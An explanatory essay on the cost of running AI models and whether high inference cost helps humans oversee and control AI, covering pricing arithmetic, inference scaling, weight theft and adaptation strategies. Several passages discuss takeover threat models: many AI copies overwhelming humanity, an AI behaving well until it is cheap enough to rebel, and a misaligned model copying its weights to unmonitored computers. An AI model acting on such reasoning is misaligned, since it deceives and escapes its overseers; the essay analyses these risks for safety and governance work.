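# High inference cost as a lever for overseeing and controlling AI

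## What it costs to run an AI instance

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output, such as an answer, a piece of software or the next step of a longer task. A developer trains a model once, in a run that can occupy a large data centre for months, but every later use of the model requires more chip time and electricity. An instance is one running copy of a model, working on one task or conversation.

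People who work on AI safety disagree about how this running cost affects human control of AI. Some think a high cost protects the public because it limits how many capable instances can run and keeps most of them in large data centres, where operators can count every use. Others think this protection is only temporary. Some want governments to keep the cost high, while others think expensive AI does harm because it lets only a few people or organisations control the strongest systems. All these positions depend on claims about how much inference costs and who pays for it.

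### From parameters to tokens

Language models read and write text in tokens, fragments that are on average a little shorter than an English word. A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. Any capable model has billions of them. To produce a token, a chip passes a numerical version of the text so far through the parameters, layer by layer, and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each parameter in use takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with 10 billion parameters needs about 20 billion floating-point operations (FLOP) per token.

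Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. The amount of arithmetic per token then depends on the number of active parameters, which may be a small share of the total, but the memory still has to hold all of them.

Arithmetic is often not the bottleneck. The parameters sit in memory next to the processor, and the chip has to read them afresh for every round of tokens. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, a paper from the research group Epoch AI, puts both demands into one formula for the simplest case, a single chip and short texts:

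chip-seconds per token = the larger of pN / (bB) and 2N / C

Here N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the bytes the chip can read per second, C the operations it can do per second, and b the batch size, meaning the number of requests the chip handles together. Only the memory term is divided by b, because one reading of the parameters can serve every request in the batch.

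Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters of two bytes each and runs on a chip that can read 4 trillion bytes and do 1,000 trillion operations a second, roughly the speeds of a data-centre chip such as Nvidia's H100. For a lone user, reading the parameters takes 5 milliseconds per token and the arithmetic takes 0.02, so the processor idles nearly all the time. With 250 users, the reading still takes 5 milliseconds and the arithmetic now takes 5 as well. This is the best batch size, because a larger batch makes everyone wait longer without lowering the cost per token. At a rent of $2 an hour, the rate that Erdil assumes for an H100, a million tokens cost $2.78 for the lone user and about one cent in the full batch. *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) derives the same pattern for the layer that scores the vocabulary, where cost per token is inversely proportional to batch size while memory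 is the constraint, and then stops falling.

Real services cost well above that minimum to run, because demand fluctuates and users want fast responses. But sharing still lowers the cost a lot for anyone who can fill a batch, whether with 250 customers or one owner's 250 agents.

Long contexts reduce the advantage. The context is everything the model has in view, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) puts the arithmetic per token at roughly twice the number of parameters, plus a term that grows with context: twice the number of layers times the width of the attention mechanism (the part that relates each token to earlier ones) times the context length. If the 10-billion-parameter model has 40 layers and a width of 5,000, a context of 50,000 tokens doubles the arithmetic. The chip also has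 to store and reread intermediate results for each earlier token. Without the compression that current models use, those results would take up about 40 gigabytes at that length, twice the size of the parameters. Users with different conversations can share the parameters but not these results, so one long conversation can take up chip memory that could have served many short ones.

The investment-research firm PitchBook explains in *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) that a chip processes a prompt in one parallel pass but generates output one token at a time, accessing memory separately for each token. This is why providers charge five or six times as much for an output token as for an input token.

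Faster output also costs more. A provider can speed up a model by splitting it over several chips, but the chips must then exchange results at every layer, and the delay limits how fast the model can generate tokens. In Erdil's simplified model, a token generated at the highest possible speed costs about three times the minimum. Listed prices also rise with speed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's most capable generally available model, lists a fast mode with up to 2.5 times the speed at double the price. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the price sheet for its top model until November 2026, lists a 50% discount for requests that can wait.

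### What the provider pays and what the customer pays

So far this section has covered the provider's cost for chips, power and buildings. The price is what the provider chooses to charge, which can differ from the cost. Many companies compete to offer Llama 3, an open-weight model (one that anyone may download and run), and Erdil found that they charged less than twice the rent of the chips.

Outsiders have only rough indications of what closed models cost to run. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's stock-market filing, revenue was $16.286 billion over the same half-year, about 1.8 times that expense. The research firm Sacra calculates ratios of 2.08 for the second quarter and 1.72 for the third, and warns that the expense covers more than serving customers. Revenue must therefore exceed the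 cost of serving by more than these ratios suggest, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

A price can also be below cost. PitchBook's *An eye on OpenAI* (2026) estimates that OpenAI spends about $2.9 billion on inference for 910 million people who pay nothing.

The difference between price and cost matters for controlling AI. Customers pay a price that a company can change overnight and a government can tax, while someone who holds the model's parameters and owns chips pays only what it costs to run the model.

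### One instance for one hour

An instance that generates 50 tokens a second continuously produces 180,000 tokens an hour, which cost $9 at $50 per million output tokens.

The assumed speed of 50 tokens a second is reasonable. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists 52.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and *Claude Fable 5.1*, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, lists 62 for Fable 5.1. The assumed price was standard for the best models until autumn 2026. Fable 5.2 now costs $40 per million output tokens, as does OpenAI's newest top model, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. At that price, an hour at the assumed speed costs $7.20. Fable 5.2 is also faster, at 103 tokens a second according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. An hour of nonstop output at that speed costs nearly $15 because the instance produces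 more tokens.

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools. When an instance runs as an agent, its input usually costs more than its output, because the software sends the whole conversation back to the model at each step. Oz points out in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* that the bill therefore grows with the square of the session's length.

Caching reduces the cost of processing the same text again. The provider stores the intermediate results from the first time and charges less to reuse them. On the GPT-6 Astra price sheet, a million input tokens cost $10 uncached, $12.50 to write to the cache, and $1 to read from it. For requests with more than 272,000 input tokens, the input and cache prices double and the output price rises by half.

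Suppose the instance writes its 180,000 tokens in 180 steps of 1,000, starting with 10,000 tokens of instructions. Its context then averages about 100,000 tokens over the hour, and the steps together send about 18 million input tokens. The second row of the table shows the same hour for an agent that starts with 300,000 tokens of documents.

| Context at the start | Output alone | Total with caching | Total without caching |
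|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | $9.00 | about $29 | about $189 |
| 300,000 tokens | $13.50 | about $166 | about $1,418 |

These calculations leave out pauses and the time the model takes to read, but their proportions are realistic. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.2, it counted 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens, a ratio of about a hundred to one, as in the first row. The average task took 44 minutes and cost $26.54, or about $36 an hour. So $9 an hour is a fair figure for writing output alone, and a working frontier agent costs several times that.

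### Buying better answers with more inference

The same model can do better work if it spends more compute on each request, which is called inference scaling. It can reason for longer before it answers, or make many attempts from which some procedure picks the best. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues call these sequential and parallel scaling. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it published a chart of the model's scores on a mathematics competition. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the chart shows that the score rose from around 20% to around 80% with a hundredfold increase in inference compute.

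Providers now let customers set a model's level of effort. Fable 5.1 has five levels, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the highest used 11 times as many output tokens as the lowest and scored 66 on the firm's index, compared with 58 for the lowest. Going from the second-highest level to the highest added only one point but raised the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76.

Using more inference can be an alternative to training a bigger model. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI, according to which ten times more inference on a task can improve performance about as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. Pre-training is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The gains often level off once inference has grown by a few orders of magnitude. These figures are only a rough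 guide, because the range is wide and the study is older than today's reasoning models.

A developer pays for extra training compute once, and for extra inference compute on every request that uses it. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and another $100 million to run over its lifetime. Using five times the training compute would add $400 million and improve every answer. Using ten times the inference compute would add $900 million if applied to every request, but only $45 million if one request in twenty is hard enough to need it. Inference scaling therefore suits rare, difficult problems. Ord notes that a user might spend 1,000 times more on a hard piece of mathematics than on a simple question. He expects inference scaling to help most where someone can check the solution objectively, or where a person would need a long time to find it.

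Developers can also use expensive inference to train a cheaper model. In this process, called distillation, a capable model produces answers or chains of reasoning, and the cheaper model learns to imitate them. The developer pays for the long reasoning once, when collecting the examples, and the cheaper model reaches some of the same results at a lower cost per use. But Epoch AI observes that distilled models tend to be more brittle and to perform better on benchmarks than on other tasks.

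### Three costs that are easy to confuse

"AI is getting cheaper" can refer to a fall in any of three quantities. The price per token is the listed rate. The fixed-capability cost is the lowest cost of reaching a set level of performance with any model available at a given date. The frontier cost is the cost of running the best available model at its best performance.

Suppose last year's best model solved 60% of a set of hard tasks. This year, a small new model also solves 60%, and a large new model solves more.

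| Model | Price per million tokens | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's best | $50 | 100,000 | $5.00 | 60% |
| This year's small model | $10 | 50,000 | $0.50 | 60% |
| This year's best | $40 | 500,000 | $20.00 | 80% |

Tokens have become cheaper, even for the best models. The cost of reaching a 60% solve rate has fallen tenfold. But running the best model on a task now costs four times as much, because the new best model generates five times as many tokens per task as the previous one.

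The cost of a task can rise even when the price per token falls. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, in autumn 2026, the price per token fell by a fifth, but the cost per task in tests by Artificial Analysis rose from $10.85 to $26.54. The number of output tokens grew two and a half times, and the score rose from 50 to 65 on almost identical versions of the index. By contrast, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

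The fixed-capability cost can also fall while the price per token rises. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models, released eight months apart in 2025, that each solved about 27% of FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems. The later model did so at a third of the cost, despite its higher price per token, because it used 5 million tokens compared with the earlier model's 43 million.

The gap between frontier models and those just behind them may matter more for safety than any single trend. In mid-2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reported that Fable 5 cost $3.48 per task on one business index and scored 12 points higher than the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which cost $0.03. This price difference makes dangerous work expensive only if the work needs those extra 12 points.

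### What "scarce" can mean

When people call advanced AI scarce, they may mean that each instance is expensive to run, that few instances are running, that they all run in a handful of large data centres, or that use is metered, so somebody records how much each user runs. These conditions often occur together today, but none of them guarantees another.

A buyer with enough money can run many agents even if each one is expensive. At the $29 an hour worked out above, a billion dollars pays for about 3,900 agents running continuously for a year. A usage cap can limit the number of agents at any price. OpenAI limits customers in the entry tier for GPT-6 Astra to a million tokens a minute, which is enough for about three such agents if cached tokens count towards the limit.

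Inference can be centralized even when it is free to the user. Hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's models free of charge, and their requests still go to data centres under contract to one company. Expensive inference can also be spread across many sites. Training a frontier model ties thousands of chips together for months, but separate instances can run in different buildings, and Ord expects heavier reliance on inference to reduce the need for monolithic data centres.

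Metering a paid service takes little extra work, since the provider already has to count tokens to bill customers. Some providers also retain data. Anthropic, for example, keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. But when someone runs an open-weight model on rented chips, they pay the full cost of inference without any model provider counting their usage, and the chip owner's bill shows hours of chip time, not what ran on them. A developer's own staff can run thousands of instances in a single building without a bill, so a count exists only if the developer decides to keep one.

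## The argument that expensive inference makes advanced AI safer

The argument that expensive inference makes advanced AI safer starts from inference scaling, where developers improve their systems by using more compute on each request. If most improvement comes this way, the strongest systems will cost a lot to run when they first appear, and few organisations will be able to run them in large numbers. Ryan Kidd made an early version of this argument in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025), a post written in January for the curriculum of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. A month later Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, made the case at greater length in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought. He revised it in October 2025 for the Centre for the Governance of AI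 and weakened some of its claims.

The argument applies only to the compute used to serve requests, which Ord calls inference at deployment. Developers can also use inference during training, as in distillation, and the finished model then need not be expensive to run. The writer Gwern raised this objection in a comment on Kidd's post, arguing that much of the point of a model like o1 was to generate training data for its successor. Kidd himself judged inference scaling to be only weakly positive for safety overall.

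### Fewer copies on the same chips

A developer that has trained a frontier model can use the same chips to run copies of it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated in 2024 that the chips could run millions of copies. Ord considers this number key to AI governance because it affects how much a new model can change the world on the day it is ready.

If each task takes 100 times more inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. A developer that could have run a million copies of an AI can run only 10,000 at the same speed, or all million at 1% of the speed. A million copies working at ten times human speed would have done 10 million days' worth of human work every day. With the more expensive inference, either option yields 100,000 days' worth.

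By Ord's figures, 1% is somewhat too low. He compares the new model with an equally powerful one that owes its ability to pre-training, but the pre-trained model would also cost more to run than its predecessor, because it would have more parameters. His appendix estimates that ten times more training compute makes a model about three times as expensive to run. The Forethought essay adds a rule of thumb that every tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. By that rule, 100 times more inference matches about 25 times more pre-training, which by Ord's estimate would have made the model about five times as expensive to run. The same compute can therefore run about 5% as many copies of the model that relies on inference as of its pre-trained equivalent, which is still a large reduction.

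### When people are cheaper than machines

The second step is to compare the cost of an AI system with a human wage. If the first human-level systems cost much less than workers, their developer could deploy them at a large profit and spend it on chips to run more copies, which would earn still more. Ord thinks inference scaling could interrupt this loop, because each tenfold increase in inference may make a system up to ten times as expensive to use. Human-level AI might even cost more, for a time, than the people it could replace. He grants that "human-level" is a rough term for systems that are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, and suggests comparing costs job by job.

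In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he supposed that AI needs to advance two generations beyond GPT-4 to transform society, and that each generation takes 100 times more compute. If developers get there through inference alone, every use of the system takes 10,000 times more compute. A system that might have cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000 an hour, and it might not affect most of the economy much at first.

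Prices would then fall, and Ord expects that the faster they fell, the faster the technology would spread. New groups of users would gain access as the price dropped from $10,000 an hour to $5,000, then $2,000, then $1,000. He thinks the public release would be more sudden without inference scaling.

Safety researchers could use the time before costs fall to study systems that are still too expensive to deploy widely, and politicians could see what is coming. Ord imagines a six-hour demonstration of superhuman AI before the United Nations General Assembly. At $1 million an hour, it would cost $6 million, which he thinks could be money well spent. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that if costs fall about tenfold a year, someone who pays $10,000 an hour today can study what will cost $10 an hour in three years. He also warned that such previews are less reliable for the more distant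 future, because model designs may change.

Commenters on Zoellner's post *cot scaling implies slower takeoff speeds*, on the online forum LessWrong, discussed how to turn this into a testing procedure. Before training its next model, a developer would give its current one, which has already passed safety tests, 100 times the usual inference. It would then ask for something dangerous, such as a design for a biological weapon, without letting the model build anything. If the current model fails even with the extra inference, the next one will probably fail with the normal amount. Developers would discover dangerous abilities one at a time, instead of several at once in a newly trained model.

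A success in such a test would be strong evidence, but a failure is harder to interpret. One critic in the discussion argued that no amount of inference would let GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, solve hard school mathematics competition problems that later models can solve. Another pointed out that a more efficient design could suddenly make an ability cheap. Ord told Wiblin that developers can't simply give a model a million times more inference and see what it would do. Models become incoherent over very long chains of reasoning unless the developer puts a lot of work into training them not to. A model may therefore fail at 100 times the usual inference because nobody has trained it to use that much, and its successor may not have the same weakness.

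For the work that current agents can do, the expensive period seems to be over, if there was one. The most capable generally available agent cost about $36 an hour in tests in late 2026, less than many professionals earn. However, in a later essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks whether hourly costs are rising as agents take on longer tasks. The argument could still be right for work that no AI system can yet do at any price.

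### Too few copies for a swarm

Kidd applied the same reasoning to a scenario by the AI researcher Holden Karnofsky, in which a huge number of human-level AI systems defeat humanity through speed and coordination. The scenario assumes that whoever trains the first such system can then afford to run several hundred million copies for a year.

When Kidd wrote, OpenAI had just announced o3, a reasoning model that set records in programming and mathematics. At its highest setting, it cost about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Ord said in his interview that a person would solve one of these puzzles for less than $5, and that o3 wrote as much text as the Encyclopaedia Britannica to do it. Kidd concluded that frontier models would cost about 1,000 times more to deploy than people had expected. If the first human-level systems were as expensive as o3, he wrote, Karnofsky's scenario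 would be much less plausible. A billion dollars buys about 330,000 tasks at $3,000 each, compared with 330 million at $3.

The o3 price is now out of date, as Kidd expected. In the same passage he wrote that inference costs were falling about tenfold a year, a rate at which a $3,000 task would cost $30 after two years. His conclusion applied to the first generation of human-level systems. It made him less worried about AI that would overwhelm people through speed or numbers, and slightly more worried about AI that is qualitatively smarter than any human.

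Wiblin drew a similar conclusion in the 80,000 Hours interview. He suggested that when the first superhuman AI arrives, the world may not have enough compute to run as many instances as a rebellion would need, and that the AI would probably realise this. If so, a system that wanted to take over would have a reason to behave well until it became cheaper to run.

One reader of Kidd's post replied that a leading developer could move its chips from research to inference and still run many very fast AI systems. High costs might stop a terrorist group or an AI that had escaped onto rented computers, but this reader had always worried more about losing control of AI inside the large companies and governments, which own enough chips to run many systems. I think the numbers support the reply, because 1% of several hundred million copies is still several million.

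Besides the effects of cost, Kidd thought that long written reasoning would make models easier to oversee, and that developers might use more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. At first he thought more reinforcement learning would be mildly good for safety, because he assumed it would reward reasoning steps that people could check. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, replied that a significant part of this training would reward final results. Kidd then added a note saying he now thought more reinforcement learning of this kind would be bad for safety. The change didn't affect his points about cost, but it removed one of his reasons for thinking that inference scaling was good for safety overall.

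### What a stolen model is worth

In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Lennart Heim of the research institute RAND explained why someone would steal a model's weights, which are its trained parameters. Training may take tens of thousands of chips, but the result is a file of a few gigabytes or terabytes, and whoever copies it can skip the training. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in chip memory, assumes that a competitor with stolen weights could serve the model "at negligible marginal cost".

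Ord's original argument contradicts that assumption. In the Forethought essay, he supposes that training compute levels off at about the scale of GPT-4 while inference per task grows a hundredfold. A thief would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling about fourfold a year. If that cost started at $100 million, it would be about $6 million two years later. The thief would still have to pay for all the inference. So would anyone who downloaded an open-weight model of the same kind, as Ord noted on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

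His appendix contains a formula that shows when this argument works. Leaving out the later stages of training, the compute a model uses over its lifetime is roughly

C = ND + dNI

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training data, d the number of answers the model gives and I the number of tokens per answer. A thief avoids the first term and pays the second, so the theft saves D / (D + dI) of the total. For models of GPT-4's generation, Ord gives rough values of 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer.

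| What the thief does with the model | Answers | Tokens per answer | Share of compute saved by theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a large public service | 10 billion | 1,000 | 50% |
| Runs the same service with 100 times more inference | 10 billion | 100,000 | about 1% |
| Asks one question with a million times more inference | 1 | 1 billion | 99.99% |

The argument works well if the thief wants to run a business. Anthropic recently spent the equivalent of more than half its revenue on compute and infrastructure, so the marginal cost of serving a frontier model is not negligible, even if some of that money went to things other than serving. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, adds that a state such as Russia couldn't match OpenAI's prices because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale.

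A government that wants a stolen model to do research or run its economy faces the same limit. Heim told ChinaTalk that a country with ten times more compute than its competitor effectively has ten times more AI agents working for it. Kidd expected that even after a theft, the country with the most chips and electricity might come out ahead. But this limit helps only if the thief is short of chips. Ord was unsure about well-resourced thieves, who could get a lot out of stolen weights but could perhaps have trained their own model.

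Kidd also thought that terrorists would struggle to pay for much output from a stolen model. Since fewer groups could run the best models at full strength, he was less worried about the unilateralist's curse, the problem that when many actors can each do something harmful, the least cautious one decides for everybody.

This part of the argument is much weaker, because a terrorist group may not need much output. Even at o3's old price of $3,000 a task, ten answers would cost $30,000. Renting the hardware is also affordable. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. That fits in the memory of 25 Nvidia H100 chips, though the text it is processing would require a few more. At $2 an hour per chip, 25 chips cost $1,200 a day.

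Ord conceded the point in his October revision, writing that inference scaling would only "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights. He also added a paragraph about attackers who want high performance on a small number of tasks, such as finding the information needed for chemical or biological weapons. He wrote that inference scaling may make this threat worse, because more models can reach the level these attackers need. By the rule of thumb in the Forethought essay, a model with a hundredth of the pre-training compute can match a stronger one if it uses about 700 times more inference. That would be ruinous for a company with millions of customers, but an attacker who needs only a few answers would pay $70 for each instead of 10 cents. The rule holds only until the gains from extra inference level off.

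Another drawback, according to Kidd, is that models may have fewer parameters if developers rely on inference for performance, and smaller files are easier to steal. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage explains that size matters because an operator can restrict how much data leaves the data centre. The restriction doesn't get in the way of normal use, since almost nobody who uses a model needs the weights themselves. If a thief could smuggle out 10 gigabytes a day without setting off an alarm, copying a 2-terabyte model would take 200 days, but copying one a tenth of that size would take only 20.

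### Harms that need many runs and harms that need few

A high price protects people from some harmful uses of AI far better than from others, depending mostly on how many hours of AI work each use needs. The table compares $30 an hour, close to what a frontier agent costs now, with $3,000 an hour. The hours are illustrative guesses.

| Harmful project | Agent-hours | Cost at $30 an hour | Cost at $3,000 an hour |
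|---|---|---|---|
| One plan for an attack, from a single ten-hour run | 10 | $300 | $30,000 |
| A long attempt to break into one well-defended network | 1,000 | $30,000 | $3 million |
| Personalised fraud against a million people, half an hour each | 500,000 | $15 million | $1.5 billion |
| Surveillance of 50 million people, one minute each per day, for a year | 304 million | $9 billion | $912 billion |
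| A million agents working nonstop for a year | 8.8 billion | $263 billion | $26 trillion |

The higher price would probably end the fraud. At $30 an hour, the criminal spends $15 on each target and makes money if the average target loses more than that. At $3,000 an hour, each target costs $1,500, and few frauds bring in that much on average. The surveillance programme, which a rich government could afford at the lower price, would be too expensive for almost any government at the higher one. But the single plan costs $30,000 even at the higher price, and an attacker who hopes to kill many people or sabotage a power grid may well pay that.

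Some attacks take many attempts but need only one success. Suppose each ten-hour run has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding. With $300,000, an attacker can make 1,000 attempts at the lower price and has a 63% chance of at least one success. The same money buys only ten attempts at the higher price, and the chance falls to 1%. The higher price protects against such attacks, but only while the model is unreliable. If a better model succeeds one time in ten, ten attempts give a 65% chance. The attacker also has to recognise which attempt worked, which is much easier for software that breaks into a computer than for an untested weapon design.

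Several of the motives on Banerjee's list fit the same scheme. A state might steal an unreleased model to speed up its own AI research, and the benefit would grow with the number of copies the state could run. A misaligned model might copy its weights to computers that nobody monitors. One copy would be enough for the escape, and it could keep running as long as it could get a few dozen chips, but a rebellion of the kind Wiblin described would take far more.

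Harms that need few runs are also harder to notice. Ord points out that if one user applies a million times more inference than normal to a single problem, the total is still small compared with training compute, so a regulator who only adds up compute might miss it. The billion-token answer in the earlier table would cost $40,000 at the current price of $40 per million output tokens. A provider that keeps records for each customer could easily spot that bill, but it would have no record if the attacker ran stolen or downloaded weights on other chips.

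## The argument that high cost only buys time

Kidd and Ord both expected the price of running any given AI system to fall. Other researchers accept much of what they wrote but think prices fall too fast for anyone to base a safety strategy on high prices. In their view, expensive inference gives governments, companies and researchers some time to prepare for a new capability before it spreads, and the benefit depends on how they use that time.

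### Why the burden passes

Jean-Stanislas Denain made the economic case in February 2026, in a reply to Ord that Epoch AI published. Ord had argued that reinforcement learning improves models largely by teaching them to use longer outputs well, which adds to the cost of every use. Denain agrees that this expense can be large when a capability is new but doubts that it lasts. Ord compared models that were each state of the art at release, which shows how the cost of frontier models has changed but not what the same work costs a year later.

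The cost of a task is the number of tokens it takes, times the computation per token, times the price of that computation. Denain sees all three falling. Developers train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Smaller models learn to match older, larger ones, and new chips do more operations per dollar. If each factor halved in a year, the cost would fall eightfold, which is within his very rough estimate of a five- to tenfold fall per year.

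His example is an AI that can replicate the web interface of a complex economic model, at first for $50,000. At the fast end of his estimate, the job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At the slow end, it costs $2,000 after two years. At the faster rate, high prices would soon stop protecting against large-scale misuse. A fraud that needs $1.5 billion worth of agent time today would need $15 million worth two years later.

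Denain adds that the fall in inference cost may slow, because a model below some number of parameters may be too small to become a capable general agent, however well its developer distils it.

Denain also questions how much developers will have to rely on inference. In OpenAI's chart for o1, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference. Ord concluded that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference. Denain replies that the chart has few data points and no numbers on its horizontal axis, and that a better training algorithm can more than double the slope of the training curve. If he is right, developers can get more of their improvement from training, which they pay for once, and new models may cost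 less to run than Ord expects.

### Who reaches a capability, and when

Falling costs help everyone, but the largest developers can use the savings to go further. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model. It deals with the cost of training, though much of the reasoning carries over to inference:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

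Here i is the money an organisation spends on training compute, f_h converts that money into a number of operations, and f_a converts the operations into the performance p of the finished model. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a, so a given level of performance costs less each year. More organisations can therefore reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys higher performance each year, which they call the performance effect.

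Suppose a model with capability X would cost $10 billion to train today, and the cost falls tenfold every year. A developer that spends $1 billion reaches X after one year, a company that spends $10 million after three, and a small group with $100,000 after five. By then the developer's $1 billion buys as much training as $100 trillion would have bought at the start, so the developer has probably found several capabilities that nobody else has.

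Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest developers will usually reach dangerous capabilities first. They call the time before these capabilities spread to malicious or irresponsible people the critical period. Governments can use this period to make developers test their models and share the results, and to tighten controls on other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA. A developer that publishes its model's parameters ends the period at once. Shelving a model found to be uncontrollable doesn't extend the period indefinitely, because the access effect still allows more and more other developers to build one like it.

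The leaders can also use their better models to defend everyone else, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This gets harder near a performance ceiling, where further improvement has little practical use and latecomers catch up. Even then, a large developer can run more copies than an attacker. But some fields may favour the attacker anyway. For example, a very good protein model may fail to find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly weaker model.

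An organisation that can't afford to train a model has to wait, but anyone can buy a single run of somebody else's model on the day it goes on sale. High running costs therefore don't delay an attacker who needs only a few runs and can pay for them. The developer has to create that delay by choosing whom to serve.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues against trying to prevent the spread of dangerous models indefinitely and builds a strategy around the time that high cost buys. She distinguishes between policies with frontier targets and policies with fixed-capability targets. A frontier target covers the most advanced systems of the day, which stay expensive and therefore few. A fixed-capability target covers any system with a particular ability, such as helping a novice to hack the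 US power grid or engineer smallpox. That ability keeps getting cheaper, and Toner writes that it often goes from needing a world-class computing cluster to running on a gaming chip in a couple of years.

She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective every year.

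Toner instead proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an adaptation buffer. The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when that capability is widely available. Developers can delay the end by keeping their newest models private for a while, and researchers can make the buffer start earlier by testing how close current models are to the capability. If tests show that a capability is coming six months before the first model fully has it, and freely available equivalents follow a year after that model, defenders have 18 months to adapt. High inference costs can affect only the end of the buffer, and they delay it much longer for mass fraud than for a single attack plan.

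Toner suggests that governments use the buffer to train the operators of critical infrastructure, encourage companies to build the newest models into defensive software, and plan for recovery from large cyberattacks. To defend against biological attacks, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued for this kind of preparation, on the grounds that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers build advanced systems.

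Toner acknowledges that the strategy may fail. Several threats could arrive together, or a new technique could make models already in circulation much better at hacking, ending the buffer without warning. She also excludes the risk that AI systems take control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than they are. That exclusion limits the case against relying on high costs. If the danger comes from whichever system is most capable at the time, the relevant cost is the frontier cost, which can stay high while every older capability gets cheaper.

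### The comparison with cryptography

People who expect dangerous AI to spread sometimes compare its spread with that of cryptography. Until the 1970s, serious cryptography required special machines or mainframes that cost millions of dollars, and the US government could largely decide who had strong encryption. Then academic researchers published methods such as RSA, which lets people exchange encrypted messages without first sharing a secret key. Most personal computers were too slow for RSA until the early 1990s. Once they were fast enough, encryption software spread over the internet, and by about 2000 the government had given up most of its attempts to restrict it.

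Encryption and AI are both expensive to develop and nearly free to copy, and for a time the cost of running the software kept each from most people. The case of RSA suggests that slow computers can keep a published method impractical for over a decade, and that legal controls become much harder to enforce once computers are fast enough to run it.

But encryption soon reached a performance ceiling. Once a home computer could encrypt a message that nobody could break, a bigger computer gave the sender little extra benefit. The largest AI developers, by contrast, keep building more capable systems, so a government that loses control of an older capability may still have better systems for defence.

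AI also needs far more hardware than cryptography. A home computer of the 1990s could run RSA, but a model with a trillion parameters needs about 25 data-centre chips. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute explains that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Chips can be a similar bottleneck as long as a dangerous capability needs many of them. As smaller models acquire the capability, it needs fewer chips, and controlling AI becomes more like controlling cryptography.

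The biggest difference is in the consequences. Encryption mostly protects the people who use it, so the government's failure did more good than harm. An AI that finds software flaws is useful both for fixing them and for breaking in.

### Claude Mythos from April to November 2026

Anthropic's Mythos models allow a comparison between the effects of price and those of restricted access. Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic offered it only to organisations that build or maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. In June it released two versions of a successor. Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was available only to approved organisations.

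| Date | Price per million input and output tokens | Restricted version | General version |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | $25 and $125 | Mythos Preview | None |
| June 2026 | $10 and $50 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
| November 2026 | $8 and $40 | Mythos 5.2 | Fable 5.2 |

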